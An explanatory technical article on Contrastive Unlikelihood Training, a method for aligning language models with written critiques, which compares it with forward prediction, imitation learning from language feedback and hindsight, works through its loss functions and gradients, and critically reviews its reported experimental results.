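# Contrastive Unlikelihood Training (CUT): aligning language models with written judgments

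## Learning from written critiques before CUT

Contrastive Unlikelihood Training (CUT) is a method for fine-tuning large language models on written assessments of their responses. A team at Tencent AI Lab and the Chinese University of Hong Kong introduced it in December 2023, and Xu, Cai and colleagues (2024) published the final paper, *Reasons to Reject?*, in the Findings of ACL, a computational linguistics venue. Most methods for steering a model toward the responses people want start from a verdict on whether a response is good or bad, or better than another. Whoever gives the verdict usually has a reason for it, but training doesn't use the reason. CUT is an attempt to train a model on why someone rejected a response as well as on the rejection itself.

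A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, picks one, and repeats. Fine-tuning changes these probabilities by changing the model's weights.

The plainest kind of fine-tuning is maximum likelihood training (MLE). Someone supplies a target text y for an instruction x, and training raises the probability of each token in y, given the instruction and the tokens before it:

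$$L_{\text{MLE}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here N is the number of tokens in the target. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum and a token with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6, so training acts mostly on tokens to which the model assigns low probability. MLE makes the model more likely to produce any target it is trained on, whether the target is good or bad.

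In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people pick the better of two responses, and a separate reward model learns from these choices to give each response a single score. A reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization, then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly. *Constructive Large Language Models Alignment with Diverse Feedback* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gives the objective as the reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model.

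Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the reward model. It trains on pairs, each with a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the model it started from, σ is the logistic function, and β is a constant that sets how strongly the loss responds to changes in probability. The loss falls as y_w becomes more probable relative to y_l than it was under the starting model.

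### What a score leaves out

One worked example in *Reasons to Reject?* is a school word problem that asks how much James pays for 5 packs of beef, each weighing 4 pounds, at 5.50 dollars per pound. The right answer is 110 dollars, but the flawed response in the example multiplies 5 by 5.50 and gets 27.50. A hypothetical second response might correctly find that James buys 20 pounds of beef, then get the last multiplication wrong and answer 100. A grader who scores only final answers would give both a zero, even though the first response needs a missing step and the second needs better arithmetic. A written critique of the first would point to the missing total weight.

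Xu and colleagues call scalar rewards "information-sparse" for this reason. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) had already made the same criticism of comparisons in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*. A survey by Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, ranks training methods by how much of the original feedback they preserve and places preference training last, as "maximal compression".

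The argument is sound for a single example but weaker for a large dataset, because thousands of comparisons, some between responses that differ in only one step, can teach a reward model where faults tend to occur. Tayal and colleagues concede that the scale of model-written preference data increasingly justifies the loss of detail. Critiques can miss faults too. The critique in the beef example does not mention that the flawed response also swaps the numbers, giving James 4 packs of 5 pounds each.

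In the first version of the CUT paper, Xu and colleagues argued that a judgment is no harder to produce than a score, because annotators already have reasons for their scores and only have to write them down. They offered no measurements, and writing a sentence surely takes longer than clicking a button.

Scheurer and colleagues provide better evidence that written feedback and comparisons carry different information. They had the same annotators give both kinds of feedback on summaries of Reddit posts. A GPT-3 model that learned from 5,000 pieces of written feedback beat human-written summaries 31.3% of the time. Training a reward model on the comparisons and using it to pick the best of 64 summaries did better, but took more compute per summary. Combining the two methods reached 50.8%, so written feedback added something to the comparisons, though this figure comes from a separate round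 of human evaluation.

### The triplet

CUT and competing methods learn from triplets (x, y, j), where x is an instruction, y is a response, and j is a judgment of that response. A person or another model can write the judgment, which can be praise or criticism. "Critique" here means a negative judgment. The aim is for the model to keep doing what is praised and stop doing what is criticised.

In offline alignment, the model trains on an existing set of triplets, which may contain responses it didn't write. In online alignment, the model writes the responses, a judge comments on them, and the model trains on the resulting triplets. This process can repeat for several rounds. Online alignment takes more work because each round needs new judgments, but those judgments address the model's own mistakes.

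Before proposing CUT, Xu and colleagues adapted three older ideas to this setting and found fault with each.

### Forward prediction

Forward prediction trains the model to write the response and then the judgment of it:

$$L_f = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) - \frac{1}{Q}\sum_t \log p(j_t \mid j_{<t}, y, x)$$

Q is the length of the judgment. Given the beef problem, the model learns to produce the 27.50 response, followed by the critique about the missing multiplication.

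The objection is about order. The response comes first, so getting better at the judgment need not make the response any better.

*Dialog-based Language Learning* (Weston, 2016) introduced forward prediction for dialogue, which trains a model to predict a teacher's reply to a learner's answer. For example, a simulated teacher asks where Mary is, the learner says "bedroom", and the teacher replies that the answer is kitchen. In one test, only 1% of the recorded answers were right, and the teacher gave feedback in words but no rewards. Forward prediction still reached 99% accuracy on the simpler of two datasets. A rival method that imitated only rewarded answers had no examples to learn from and scored 29%.

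Weston's result is compatible with the objection because the model had a fixed list of candidate answers. To predict the teacher's reply, it scored those candidates against the question and compared the likely ones with the learner's answer. Predicting "no, that's wrong" therefore required some idea of what was right, and the model used the same scoring to produce its answers at test time. A large language model has no such step. The response is already in its context when it predicts the judgment, and it does not have to work out a better one first. Learning to predict judgments may still improve its responses through the shared weights, but this is not guaranteed.

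The adaptation also differs from Weston's version in that the first term of L_f trains the model to imitate the response, whether or not it is faulty. If the adapted method does badly, the cause may be this imitation of bad responses rather than the judgments.

Other work suggests that commentary on mistakes can help. *Gaining Wisdom from Setbacks* (2023), which the CUT paper cites under forward prediction, used analyses of flawed outputs as training data and reported better alignment than ordinary supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. However, the feedback needs to be balanced. In *Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop* (2016), which applied forward prediction to online learning, too much of one kind of feedback could lead the model to give the same output whatever the input. It is fair to object that forward prediction need not improve the response, but too strong to say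 that it does not.

### Imitation learning from language feedback

Imitation learning from language feedback (ILF) turns the judgment into a better response and trains on that. The model reads x, y and j and writes a revised response ŷ. In the plain version, MLE then pairs the revision with the original instruction:

$$L_i = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_t \log p(\hat{y}_t \mid \hat{y}_{<t}, x)$$

For the beef problem, the model takes the question, the response that answered 27.50 and the critique, and writes a revision that gets 20 pounds and 110 dollars. Training then uses only the question and the revision, so the critique does not enter the loss.

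Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, built the first version of this method with only 100 pieces of human feedback. They sampled 20 revisions of each summary, kept the one whose text embedding was closest to that of the feedback, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on the revisions they kept. In their 2023 paper, they named the method and selected revisions differently, using a model to judge whether each revision incorporated the feedback and keeping the one with the highest probability of "yes".

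A second version also keeps the original response. Yu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 suggest improvements to a smaller model's answers, had the smaller model revise its answers, and treated each revision as preferred to its original. These pairs can be used for DPO. In the beef example, the 110 response is y_w and the 27.50 response is y_l. The CUT paper calls the two versions ILF-MLE and ILF-DPO.

One objection is that the method depends on how well the model can revise, and its inventors' own experiments support this. Scheurer and colleagues asked GPT-3 models of four sizes to remove specific offensive words from a sentence. The largest, with 175 billion parameters, produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time. The next largest did so 8.7% of the time, and the two smallest about 1%. In the 2023 study, human raters checked whether revisions fixed the most important point in the feedback.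 With the selection step, 57.4% did. Without any feedback, the model still fixed that point 30.8% of the time, so a good part of the benefit came from trying again.

GPT-3 dates from 2020. The weakness shrinks as models get better at revising, and it was never a flaw in the loss itself.

Xu and colleagues also object that such methods cannot learn from mistakes. This is true of ILF-MLE, which never trains on the faulty response, but not of ILF-DPO, which uses the faulty response as the rejected half of every pair. The paper's related-work section nevertheless cites Yu and colleagues as an example of the problem. ILF-DPO does lose information about where the mistake is, because its loss compares two whole responses without the critique that pointed to the missing step.

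### Hindsight

Hindsight methods change the instruction to suit the response. The idea comes from reinforcement learning for goals: an agent that misses its target has still reached somewhere, and it can learn from the attempt as a success at reaching that other place. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers*, applied this to reasoning tasks. When the model got a problem wrong, they replaced the instruction with one that the wrong answer satisfied. (Both versions of the CUT paper describe this backwards, attaching a request for a good or correct answer to the low-scoring response.)

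Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023), in *Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback*, put a worse response after the word "Bad" and a better one after "Good" in a single sequence. At test time they prompted the model with "Good". Zhang and colleagues scripted their instructions from whether the answer was correct, and Liu and colleagues filled in templates from human ratings, so neither method used free-form critiques.

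With triplets, the judgment itself takes the place of the label:

$$L_h = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, j)$$

The model takes the beef question and the critique about the missing multiplication as input, and learns to produce the 27.50 response because that is the response that fits the critique.

The 27.50 response is now an MLE target, so training makes this bad response more likely when the critique is attached. Because the model uses the same weights with or without a critique, the response can also become more likely when users ask the question alone.

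This is the most convincing of the three objections, but it applies to a reduced version of the method. The adapted loss L_h leaves out Zhang and colleagues' contrastive loss, which directly guards against this kind of leakage by raising the probability of an output under its own instruction and lowering it under the others.

CUT uses unlikelihood training, which lowers the probability of chosen tokens. Earlier results with this kind of training were discouraging, which is a reason to choose the penalised tokens carefully. Liu and colleagues tested a model trained with an unlikelihood loss on negatively rated responses. When human raters compared its summaries with those of Chain of Hindsight, they preferred Chain of Hindsight 61.7% of the time and the unlikelihood model 21.4% of the time. On dialogue, adding the unlikelihood loss to ordinary fine-tuning made the results worse.

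### Was it the first systematic exploration?

Both versions of the CUT paper claim "the first systematic exploration" of aligning language models with judgments, which is wrong if read broadly. In 2016 Weston compared four training strategies across ten kinds of teacher feedback on two datasets. For *Learning New Skills after Deployment* (2022), Xu, Ung and colleagues at Meta AI collected over 14,000 dialogues with ratings, free-text comments and specific reasons for failure, then compared several ways of learning from them. One was to use the comments as training targets, much as in forward prediction. Free-text comments helped, but feedback on a particular component, such as a bad search query, helped more.

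Earlier work on large language models also came close to CUT. Scheurer and colleagues tested written feedback against comparisons and ordinary fine-tuning at three dataset sizes. Two months before CUT appeared, Yu and colleagues trained one base model on critiques, revisions and preferences in turn, using both RLHF and DPO.

Xu and colleagues compared forward prediction, ILF and hindsight on the same triplets for general instruction-following, which none of these studies did. Their versions of forward prediction and hindsight differ slightly from the originals, so a poor score for either is weaker evidence against the original method.

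## How CUT finds and penalises faulty tokens

Most of the words in a flawed response are usually fine, so CUT lowers the probability of only the tokens that look faulty and trains on the rest as usual. It finds the faulty tokens by comparing the probabilities the model itself assigns to the response's tokens when given the true critique and when given false praise.

### The three data types

Xu and colleagues sort their training examples into three types and illustrate them with the beef problem. In an Align-P example, the response gives the correct answer, 110 dollars, and the judgment is a stock sentence of praise: "Your response to the instruction is satisfactory." An Align-N example pairs the flawed response, which ends "So 5 × 5.50 = 27.50 dollars", with its true critique. A Misalign example pairs the same flawed response with the stock praise, so it needs no extra annotation.

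| Type | Response | Judgment | Fits the instruction alone? | Fits the instruction plus the judgment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Align-P | 110 dollars | praise | yes | yes |
| Align-N | 27.50 dollars | true critique | no | yes |
| Misalign | 27.50 dollars | false praise | no | no |

The last column makes sense if the task is to write a response that deserves the given judgment. A response that forgets the multiplication fits the critique, which describes that mistake, but not the praise.

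### The detection rule

CUT runs the flawed response through the model twice, once with the true critique j⁻ in the input and once with the false praise j⁺. The model writes nothing new in either run. It only assigns a probability to each token of the existing response. CUT flags token t as inappropriate if

$$p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, j^-) > \lambda \cdot p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, j^+)$$

where λ is a constant of at least 1.

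Bayes' rule shows why this comparison should find errors. For a model whose probabilities are all consistent with one another,

$$\frac{p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, j^-)}{p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, j^+)} = \frac{p(j^- \mid y_{\le t}, x)\,/\,p(j^+ \mid y_{\le t}, x)}{p(j^- \mid y_{<t}, x)\,/\,p(j^+ \mid y_{<t}, x)}$$

The right-hand side is the odds of the critique against the praise after token t, divided by the same odds before it. CUT therefore flags a token if it multiplies the odds of this critique by more than λ. The calculation in the beef response could still come out right up to the word "So" in the last sentence. When the next token is "5" instead of "20", the critique about the missing multiplication becomes much more likely.

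Real language models satisfy this equation only roughly, and the method depends on the model treating the critique as a description of the response that follows. Xu and colleagues give the example of a response with a small capitalisation error. The model assigns the wrong "a" a much higher probability after the critique than after the praise. This single example is weak evidence of how often the rule picks the right token.

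Raising λ makes the rule stricter, so CUT flags fewer harmless tokens but misses more real faults. At λ = 1.1, an 11% higher probability under the critique is enough to flag a token.

When a response's mistake is leaving something out, the rule can only flag the point where the response continues without the missing step. The rule also depends on the judge, and Xu and colleagues warn that inaccurate judgments can lead CUT to mistake faulty tokens for appropriate ones, and vice versa.

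### The two losses

CUT's loss for a flawed response has two parts. With U as the set of flagged tokens, the first is

$$L_1 = -\frac{1}{N}\Big(\sum_{t \notin U} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) + \sum_{t \in U} \alpha\, p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, j^-)^{\gamma} \log\big(1 - p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\big)\Big)$$

The first sum is MLE on the unflagged tokens. The second is unlikelihood training on the flagged ones, with a weight that α scales and γ makes more or less sensitive to the token's probability under the critique. In both sums, the prompt contains the instruction but not the critique, which is used only to select and weight the flagged tokens. The model therefore learns to avoid those tokens even when no critique is given.

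The loss in the first version of the paper had no γ and gave every flagged token the same weight α. Setting γ to 0 recovers that loss.

CUT applies MLE to unflagged tokens, so any fault it misses becomes a training target. For instance, the beef critique doesn't mention the swapped packs and pounds, so CUT may well leave "4 packs" unflagged and make it more probable. Hindsight training keeps the critique in the input when it imitates a flawed response, but L₁ omits it, so the model learns to reproduce missed faults in its ordinary behaviour.

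The second part of the loss depends on whether the response is good:

$$L_2 = \begin{cases} -\frac{1}{N}\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) & \text{good response} \\[4pt] -\frac{1}{N}\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, j^-) & \text{flawed response} \end{cases}$$

L₂ is the ordinary fine-tuning loss when the response is good, and the hindsight loss, with the critique in the input, when it is flawed. The contrast is meant to teach the model to associate flawed responses with inputs that include a critique, rather than with the instruction alone. The total loss is L₁ + L₂.

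The formula doesn't specify whether gradients should flow through the weight in L₁. If they do, minimising L₁ also lowers a flagged token's probability given the critique, while minimising L₂ raises it. Treating the weight as a constant avoids this conflict.

### A worked example

The example below uses invented probabilities for three tokens of the 27.50 response, with λ = 1.2, α = 0.5 and γ = 1.

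| Token | With critique | With praise | Ratio | Instruction alone | Flagged? | Contribution to L₁ × N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "5" after "So" | 0.60 | 0.20 | 3.0 | 0.30 | yes | 0.11 |
| "27" after "5 × 5.50 =" | 0.90 | 0.88 | 1.02 | 0.89 | no | 0.12 |
| "had" after "James" | 0.003 | 0.002 | 1.5 | 0.002 | yes | 0.000003 |

The "5" is the real mistake. Its weight is 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.30, and −log(1 − 0.30) is 0.36, so it contributes 0.11.

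The "27" is part of a wrong final answer, but it is correct arithmetic given the tokens before it, so the model assigns it a high probability whichever judgment it is given. CUT therefore trains the model to keep generating it. A method that penalised the final answer would discourage a correct multiplication.

The word "had" is harmless, and the critique raises its probability by only a tenth of a percentage point. The rule flags it anyway because it compares ratios. The penalty is close to zero, but the flag also removes "had" from the MLE sum, where it would have contributed 6.2, more than everything else in the table combined. So the main effect of falsely flagging a very improbable token is that the model isn't trained to make that token more likely.

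### What the penalty does to other tokens

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, introduced the loss −log(1 − p) to stop language models from repeating themselves. When their baseline model always chose the most probable next token, 43% of the short word sequences in its text were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. They penalised tokens that had already appeared in the context and, at the same position, raised the probability of the true next token. CUT has no true next token at a flagged position, because the critique describes the error without supplying a corrected response.

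The gradient shows what happens instead. A model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Let p be the probability of the flagged token c, with logit z_c, and let p_i be the probability of any other token i. Then

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_c}\big[-\log(1-p)\big] = \frac{1}{1-p}\cdot p(1-p) = p, \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial z_i}\big[-\log(1-p)\big] = -\frac{p\,p_i}{1-p}$$

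Training moves each logit against its gradient, so the flagged token's logit falls in proportion to p, and every other logit rises in proportion to its own token's current probability. Suppose the model gives probability 0.30 to the faulty "5", 0.40 to "4" and 0.20 to the correct "20". Before weighting, the penalty pushes the logit of "4" up by 0.17 and that of "20" up by 0.09. The wrong alternative gains twice as much because it already had twice the probability. CUT can steer a model away from a mistake, but to produce the right answer instead, the model must already give it a high probability or learn it from other examples.

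Pushing a token's probability down can also do wider damage. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe a "squeezing effect" in which pushing down an already improbable token makes most other tokens less probable too, and the lost probability goes largely to the token that was already most probable. They tested this with DPO on small Pythia and Qwen models, using preferred and rejected responses that the models hadn't written. The log-probability of the tokens the model ranked first rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs, while those of the other responses they tracked fell, including the preferred ones. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this effect may explain why some models start to repeat phrases.

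The problem also affects methods other than DPO. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) found that the likelihood of correct responses can rise only slightly or even fall during training with GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm for reasoning. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) adds machine unlearning to the list of affected methods, and notes that many of them reverse the sign of the learning rate, so the usual convergence guarantees no longer hold.

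Unlikelihood training is safer than that kind of reversal. Reversing ordinary MLE lowers z_c by 1 − p and raises each other logit by p_i. The unlikelihood gradient is the same vector multiplied by p/(1 − p). The two are equal for a token with probability 0.5, but for "had", which has probability 0.002, the unlikelihood gradient is about 500 times smaller. The penalty therefore almost disappears for improbable tokens, where Ren and Sutherland found negative gradients most harmful. The weight in the final version of L₁ shrinks it further if the token is also improbable under the critique. However, the gradient's direction is unchanged, so when the penalised token is more likely, the most probable alternatives still gain most.

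To counter squeezing in DPO, Ren and Sutherland first fine-tuned the model on both the preferred and the rejected responses, so that the rejected ones were no longer improbable when DPO began. After four epochs of DPO, the resulting model's answers beat those of an ordinary DPO model in 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude. CUT's second loss also trains on flawed responses, but with the critique in the prompt, so any protection it gives against squeezing would have to carry over to prompts without a critique.

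### Which parts matter

Xu and colleagues tested CUT by removing one part at a time, starting from LLaMA2-chat-13b. The scores below come from the first version of the paper. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The summarisation score measures overlap with reference summaries. One cell is empty because the instruction-following data contained no Align-P examples.

| Training | TruthfulQA | Summarisation |
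|---|---|---|
| None (LLaMA2-chat-13b) | 45.44 | 23.44 |
| Full CUT | 48.84 | 40.05 |
| Without L₁ | 39.01 | 37.46 |
| Without L₂ on good responses | – | 27.73 |
| Without L₂ on flawed responses | 46.42 | 33.60 |
| Unlikelihood on every token of flawed responses | failed to converge | failed to converge |

The final paper's ablation also removes the γ weighting. As expected, the scores for that variant match the full CUT scores here, because the first version had no γ weighting.

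Removing L₁ lowers the TruthfulQA score by almost ten points and leaves the model worse than it was before training. But this row of results repeats the comparison with hindsight, so it isn't independent evidence. With no Align-P examples, L₂ alone is the hindsight loss, and the paper's hindsight baseline also scores 39.01. The two summarisation scores match too, at 37.46, which is harder to explain. The summarisation dataset contains good responses, and for those L₂ as written leaves the judgment out of the input while the hindsight loss includes it. Perhaps the code for hindsight leaves it out too, or perhaps Xu and colleagues entered the hindsight result in both tables.

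The row without L₂ on flawed responses is more informative. L₁ alone raises TruthfulQA by only one point over the untrained model, and the hindsight term alone lowers it by more than six, yet together they raise it by 3.4. This may be because L₂ improves detection by training the model to connect critiques with the responses they describe, a connection the detection rule relies on. But L₂ could also raise the probability of every token under the critique, including the good ones, causing more false flags. The ablation can't separate these effects.

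Good examples matter most on summarisation. Without them, the model scores only about four points higher than the untrained model. Penalising mistakes is a poor way to teach a model what a summary in this dataset looks like.

Xu and colleagues take the failure to converge as evidence that token detection is important. Penalising every token would go wrong because most tokens in a flawed response are ordinary words that a good response needs too, and the unlikelihood loss is largest for those the model is surest of. At a probability of 0.999, the loss is 6.9. Meanwhile, L₂ raises the probability of the same tokens whenever the critique is in the input, so the two losses oppose each other over the whole response.

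This only rules out penalising every token. To show that critiques identify the right tokens, CUT would have to beat a version that penalises the same number of tokens at random. Welleck and colleagues ran a similar test on repetition. Penalising random tokens in generated text reduced it, though less than penalising repeated tokens did. Some of CUT's benefit could likewise come from penalising some of the tokens in a flawed response, regardless of which ones.

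Leaving the flagged tokens out of the loss would be another useful control. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate)* (2025) describes a method that either leaves high-risk tokens out of the loss or applies an unlikelihood loss to them, and trains normally on the rest. Comparing these two options in CUT would show how much of the benefit comes from suppressing faults and how much from not imitating them.

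### Training recipe

CUT uses LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. For the first version, Xu and colleagues chose λ from 1.1, 1.2 and 1.5, and α from 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The commands published with their code use λ = 1.2 and α = 0.5 for training on Shepherd, a set of 1,317 judged responses, and λ = 1.1 and α = 1 for the first round of online training. These commands have no option for γ, so they correspond to the first version's loss.

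Both commands add LoRA matrices of rank 16 to the model's feed-forward layers and train for one epoch, with a batch size of 8 and a peak learning rate of 0.0004. On Shepherd that comes to only about 165 updates, and the learning rate warms up over the first 100.

Online training starts from LLaMA2-chat, which already answers most instructions well. In one sample, 713 of its 1,000 responses earned praise. Xu and colleagues found that too many Align-P examples hurt the results, possibly through overfitting, so they chose a downsampling ratio of 0.25 for these examples.

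CUT computes three sets of probabilities for each flawed response: with the instruction alone, with the critique and with the false praise. L₂ can reuse the set from the critique run. This extra computation happens only in training. At inference the prompt is the standard Alpaca template, a short request to complete the task followed by the user's instruction, with no judgment in it, so the finished model takes no more compute to run than the one it started from.

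### DualCUT

Liu and Chen (2024), in *FaGeL*, extended CUT for a household agent that gathers data from sensors in clothing and furniture. Users may like some of the agent's suggestions and dislike others, so they wanted the agent to learn from praise as well as criticism. Liu and Chen also report that some of CUT's false positives are low-probability tokens, like "had" in the worked example.

The DualCUT method flags a token as faulty only if its probability under the critique exceeds λ₁ times its probability under praise, λ₂ times its probability with no judgment, and a small fixed floor. The comparison with no judgment guards against flagging a token when the praise lowers its probability and the critique has no effect. This comparison adds little computation because the loss already uses the probability with no judgment.

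DualCUT uses a corresponding rule to find tokens that praise makes more probable, and gives them extra weight in MLE. The penalty on a faulty token is between α/2 and α, depending on how much the critique raises the token's probability compared with having no judgment. DualCUT's loss has no equivalent of L₂.

DualCUT trains every token outside its two sets with ordinary MLE. With a floor of 0.01, MLE would therefore strongly raise the probability of the falsely flagged "had", which otherwise receives only a negligible penalty. This does not matter for a harmless word like "had". But when another author wrote the response, the model may also assign a very low probability to a real mistake, and the floor would then train the model to make that mistake.

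Liu and Chen tested their system in Overcooked-AI, a cooperative cooking game, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Over ten games, the system scored 11.3% higher than ProAgent, an earlier language-model agent. They did not compare DualCUT with CUT. Their system also included components that looked for errors in the agent's reasoning and wrote comments on them, so the gain over ProAgent can't be credited to the new token rules.

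## What the training experiments found

Xu and colleagues tested CUT on general instruction-following and on summarisation, mostly with the LLaMA 2 models that Meta released in 2023. CUT beat the older ways of learning from judgments on the main measure for each task. Its lead was modest in all but one experiment, where it was very large, in large part because the competing methods did poorly.

The main measure of instruction-following is the AlpacaEval win rate. The model answers 805 instructions, and GPT-4 compares each answer with one from text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons the model wins. On the AlpacaEval leaderboard, a win rate near 90% has a standard error of about one point, so a one-point gap between two strong models could easily be due to chance.

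Xu and colleagues also used four tests in which the model ranks ready-made answers instead of writing its own: TruthfulQA, ARC (school science), HellaSwag (everyday situations) and MMLU (academic subjects).

### Offline training on Shepherd

The instruction-following experiments used training data from Shepherd, a 2023 dataset for teaching models to write critiques. It has 1,317 judged responses to tasks such as maths word problems and commonsense questions. One set of runs started from LLaMA2-13b, a base model (cold start), and the other from LLaMA2-chat-13b (warm start). The scores below are from the final paper, except those for plain fine-tuning, which appear only in the first version.

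| Training | AlpacaEval, cold | TruthfulQA, cold | AlpacaEval, warm | TruthfulQA, warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.87 | 36.28 | 81.09 | 45.44 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 7.56 | 36.01 | 27.24 | 37.28 |
| Forward prediction | 7.11 | 34.28 | 33.21 | 37.69 |
| Hindsight | 10.22 | 35.61 | 36.67 | 39.01 |
| ILF-MLE | 4.01 | 37.03 | 79.31 | 45.65 |
| ILF-DPO | 3.11 | 41.84 | 83.22 | 51.51 |
| CUT | 61.06 | 49.33 | 90.73 | 52.58 |

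Before training, LLaMA2-13b won on only 15 of the 805 instructions. After CUT, it won on most of them, and its TruthfulQA score passed that of the untrained chat model. Scores on the other three tests changed by at most 1.1 points, so CUT made these gains without damaging the models' existing knowledge.

Xu and colleagues go too far in taking the TruthfulQA gains as evidence that CUT reduces hallucination. A model can get better at ranking true answers above popular misconceptions and still invent a citation when it writes freely.

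In the first version of the paper, the loss had no γ, and the AlpacaEval scores were 62.56 for the cold start and 87.24 for the warm start. Adding the γ weighting therefore seems to have helped the chat model and made no clear difference to the base model.

The smaller leads in the table call for some caution. Xu and colleagues chose λ, α and γ from 24 possible combinations without describing a validation set, and their published training commands hold out no data for one. If they chose by test score, CUT's reported results are somewhat inflated. The paper's full table also gives ILF-MLE identical ARC, HellaSwag and MMLU scores for both starting models, almost certainly because of a copying error.

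### What the baselines had to learn from

The Shepherd training set had no Align-P examples, so every response was flawed. Forward prediction and hindsight both trained the model to imitate these responses. With hindsight, the model also had no good responses to learn from about what to do when the prompt contains praise. This probably explains why both methods severely degraded a chat model that already won 81% of its comparisons.

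Plain fine-tuning on the same responses, without the judgments, lowered LLaMA2-chat-13b's score from 81.09 to 27.24, which shows how much harm the responses do on their own. In the first version of the paper, Xu and colleagues pointed out that the judgment-based baselines did about as well as this and concluded that older methods "cannot effectively utilize judgments". The scores are close for the cold start, but for the warm start forward prediction scored 6 points higher than plain fine-tuning and hindsight 9 points higher. Chance would not easily explain those gaps, so the judgments did limit the damage, though they came nowhere near undoing it.

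The final paper drops the plain fine-tuning row, although it is the best evidence for CUT. From either starting point, models trained with CUT scored more than 50 points higher than models plainly fine-tuned on the same flawed responses, so something in the method made harmful data useful.

The comparison can't show whether the critiques were responsible. A simple control would shuffle them, pairing each response with a critique of a different response. If CUT still scored near 61, the content of the critiques would matter little.

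The comparison also lacks a baseline trained on good answers. The AlpacaEval leaderboard suggests how well one might score. Alpaca-7b, a smaller and older model trained by ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, scored 26.5, well above every cold-start baseline in the table. Vicuna-13b, trained on ChatGPT conversations, scored 70.4. Both used tens of thousands of examples, so CUT's 61.06 from 1,317 flawed ones is still impressive. But its 50-point lead over hindsight mostly shows how badly hindsight performs without good answers to train on.

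Xu and colleagues point out that ILF depends on the model's own revisions, and a base model that can hardly follow instructions won't revise well. In the warm start, where the revisions were presumably better, ILF-DPO was CUT's strongest competitor. CUT beat it by 7.5 points on AlpacaEval but by only 1.1 on TruthfulQA, and without the γ weighting, CUT's TruthfulQA score of 48.84 would have been lower than ILF-DPO's.

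### Summarisation

The summarisation experiment is a fairer test of the older methods, because its training data include good responses. The data come from a 2022 OpenAI study of models that critique their own work. Xu and colleagues trained on 10,827 judged examples and tested on 1,939. The table gives overlap scores, and those for plain fine-tuning again come from the first version.

| Training | LLaMA2-13b | LLaMA2-chat-13b |
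|---|---|---|
| None | 10.87 | 23.44 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 33.20 | 33.56 |
| Forward prediction | 38.51 | 38.46 |
| Hindsight | 35.29 | 37.46 |
| ILF-MLE | 25.44 | 34.66 |
| ILF-DPO | 10.77 | 28.18 |
| CUT | 39.89 | 40.12 |

CUT still scores highest, but forward prediction is less than two points behind and achieves at least three quarters of CUT's gain over plain fine-tuning. Hindsight also beats plain fine-tuning here, so both older methods can make use of judgments. Learning to predict a judgment need not improve the response that comes before it, but on this dataset it did, which weakens that objection to forward prediction.

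A summary can share most of its words with the reference and still get a fact wrong, so a one- or two-point lead in word overlap does not establish that CUT's summaries were more accurate.

### Other models

Xu and colleagues also applied CUT to five other chat models, including some from 2024. They ran none of the baselines on these.

| Model | AlpacaEval before | AlpacaEval after | TruthfulQA before | TruthfulQA after |
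|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7b-chat | 71.40 | 86.94 | 43.71 | 51.40 |
| LLaMA2-13b-chat | 81.09 | 90.73 | 45.44 | 52.58 |
| LLaMA2-70b-chat | 92.70 | 93.04 | 53.09 | 55.45 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | 69.33 | 82.75 | 55.54 | 57.61 |
| Gemma-7b-instruct | 78.51 | 81.96 | 30.35 | 30.72 |
| Llama 3 8B-instruct | 93.79 | 94.09 | 51.65 | 51.82 |

The AlpacaEval gains are large for the weaker models but close to zero for the strong ones. For LLaMA2-70b-chat and Llama 3 8B, the improvement amounts to two or three instructions out of 805. The paper says that CUT "could be scaled up into larger models", but gains this small are weak evidence for that.

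Part of the reason must be that a model with a 93% win rate against text-davinci-003 has little room to improve. That can't be the only reason, because Llama 3 had plenty of room to improve on TruthfulQA and gained only 0.17 points there. Gemma had even more room and gained 0.37. The stronger models may already have given the mistakes in Shepherd's responses a low probability, since they hadn't written those responses. In that case, CUT's penalty would have had little effect.

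### Online training

Judging a model's own responses should avoid that problem. For online training, Xu and colleagues started again from LLaMA2-chat-13b and ran five rounds. In each round, the current model answered 1,000 new instructions from the Stanford Alpaca dataset, and GPT-4 either called a response perfect or said what was wrong with it. In the first round, GPT-4 called 713 responses perfect. If the downsampling ratio of 0.25 means keeping a quarter of these, the model trained on about 178 good responses and 287 flawed ones in that round.

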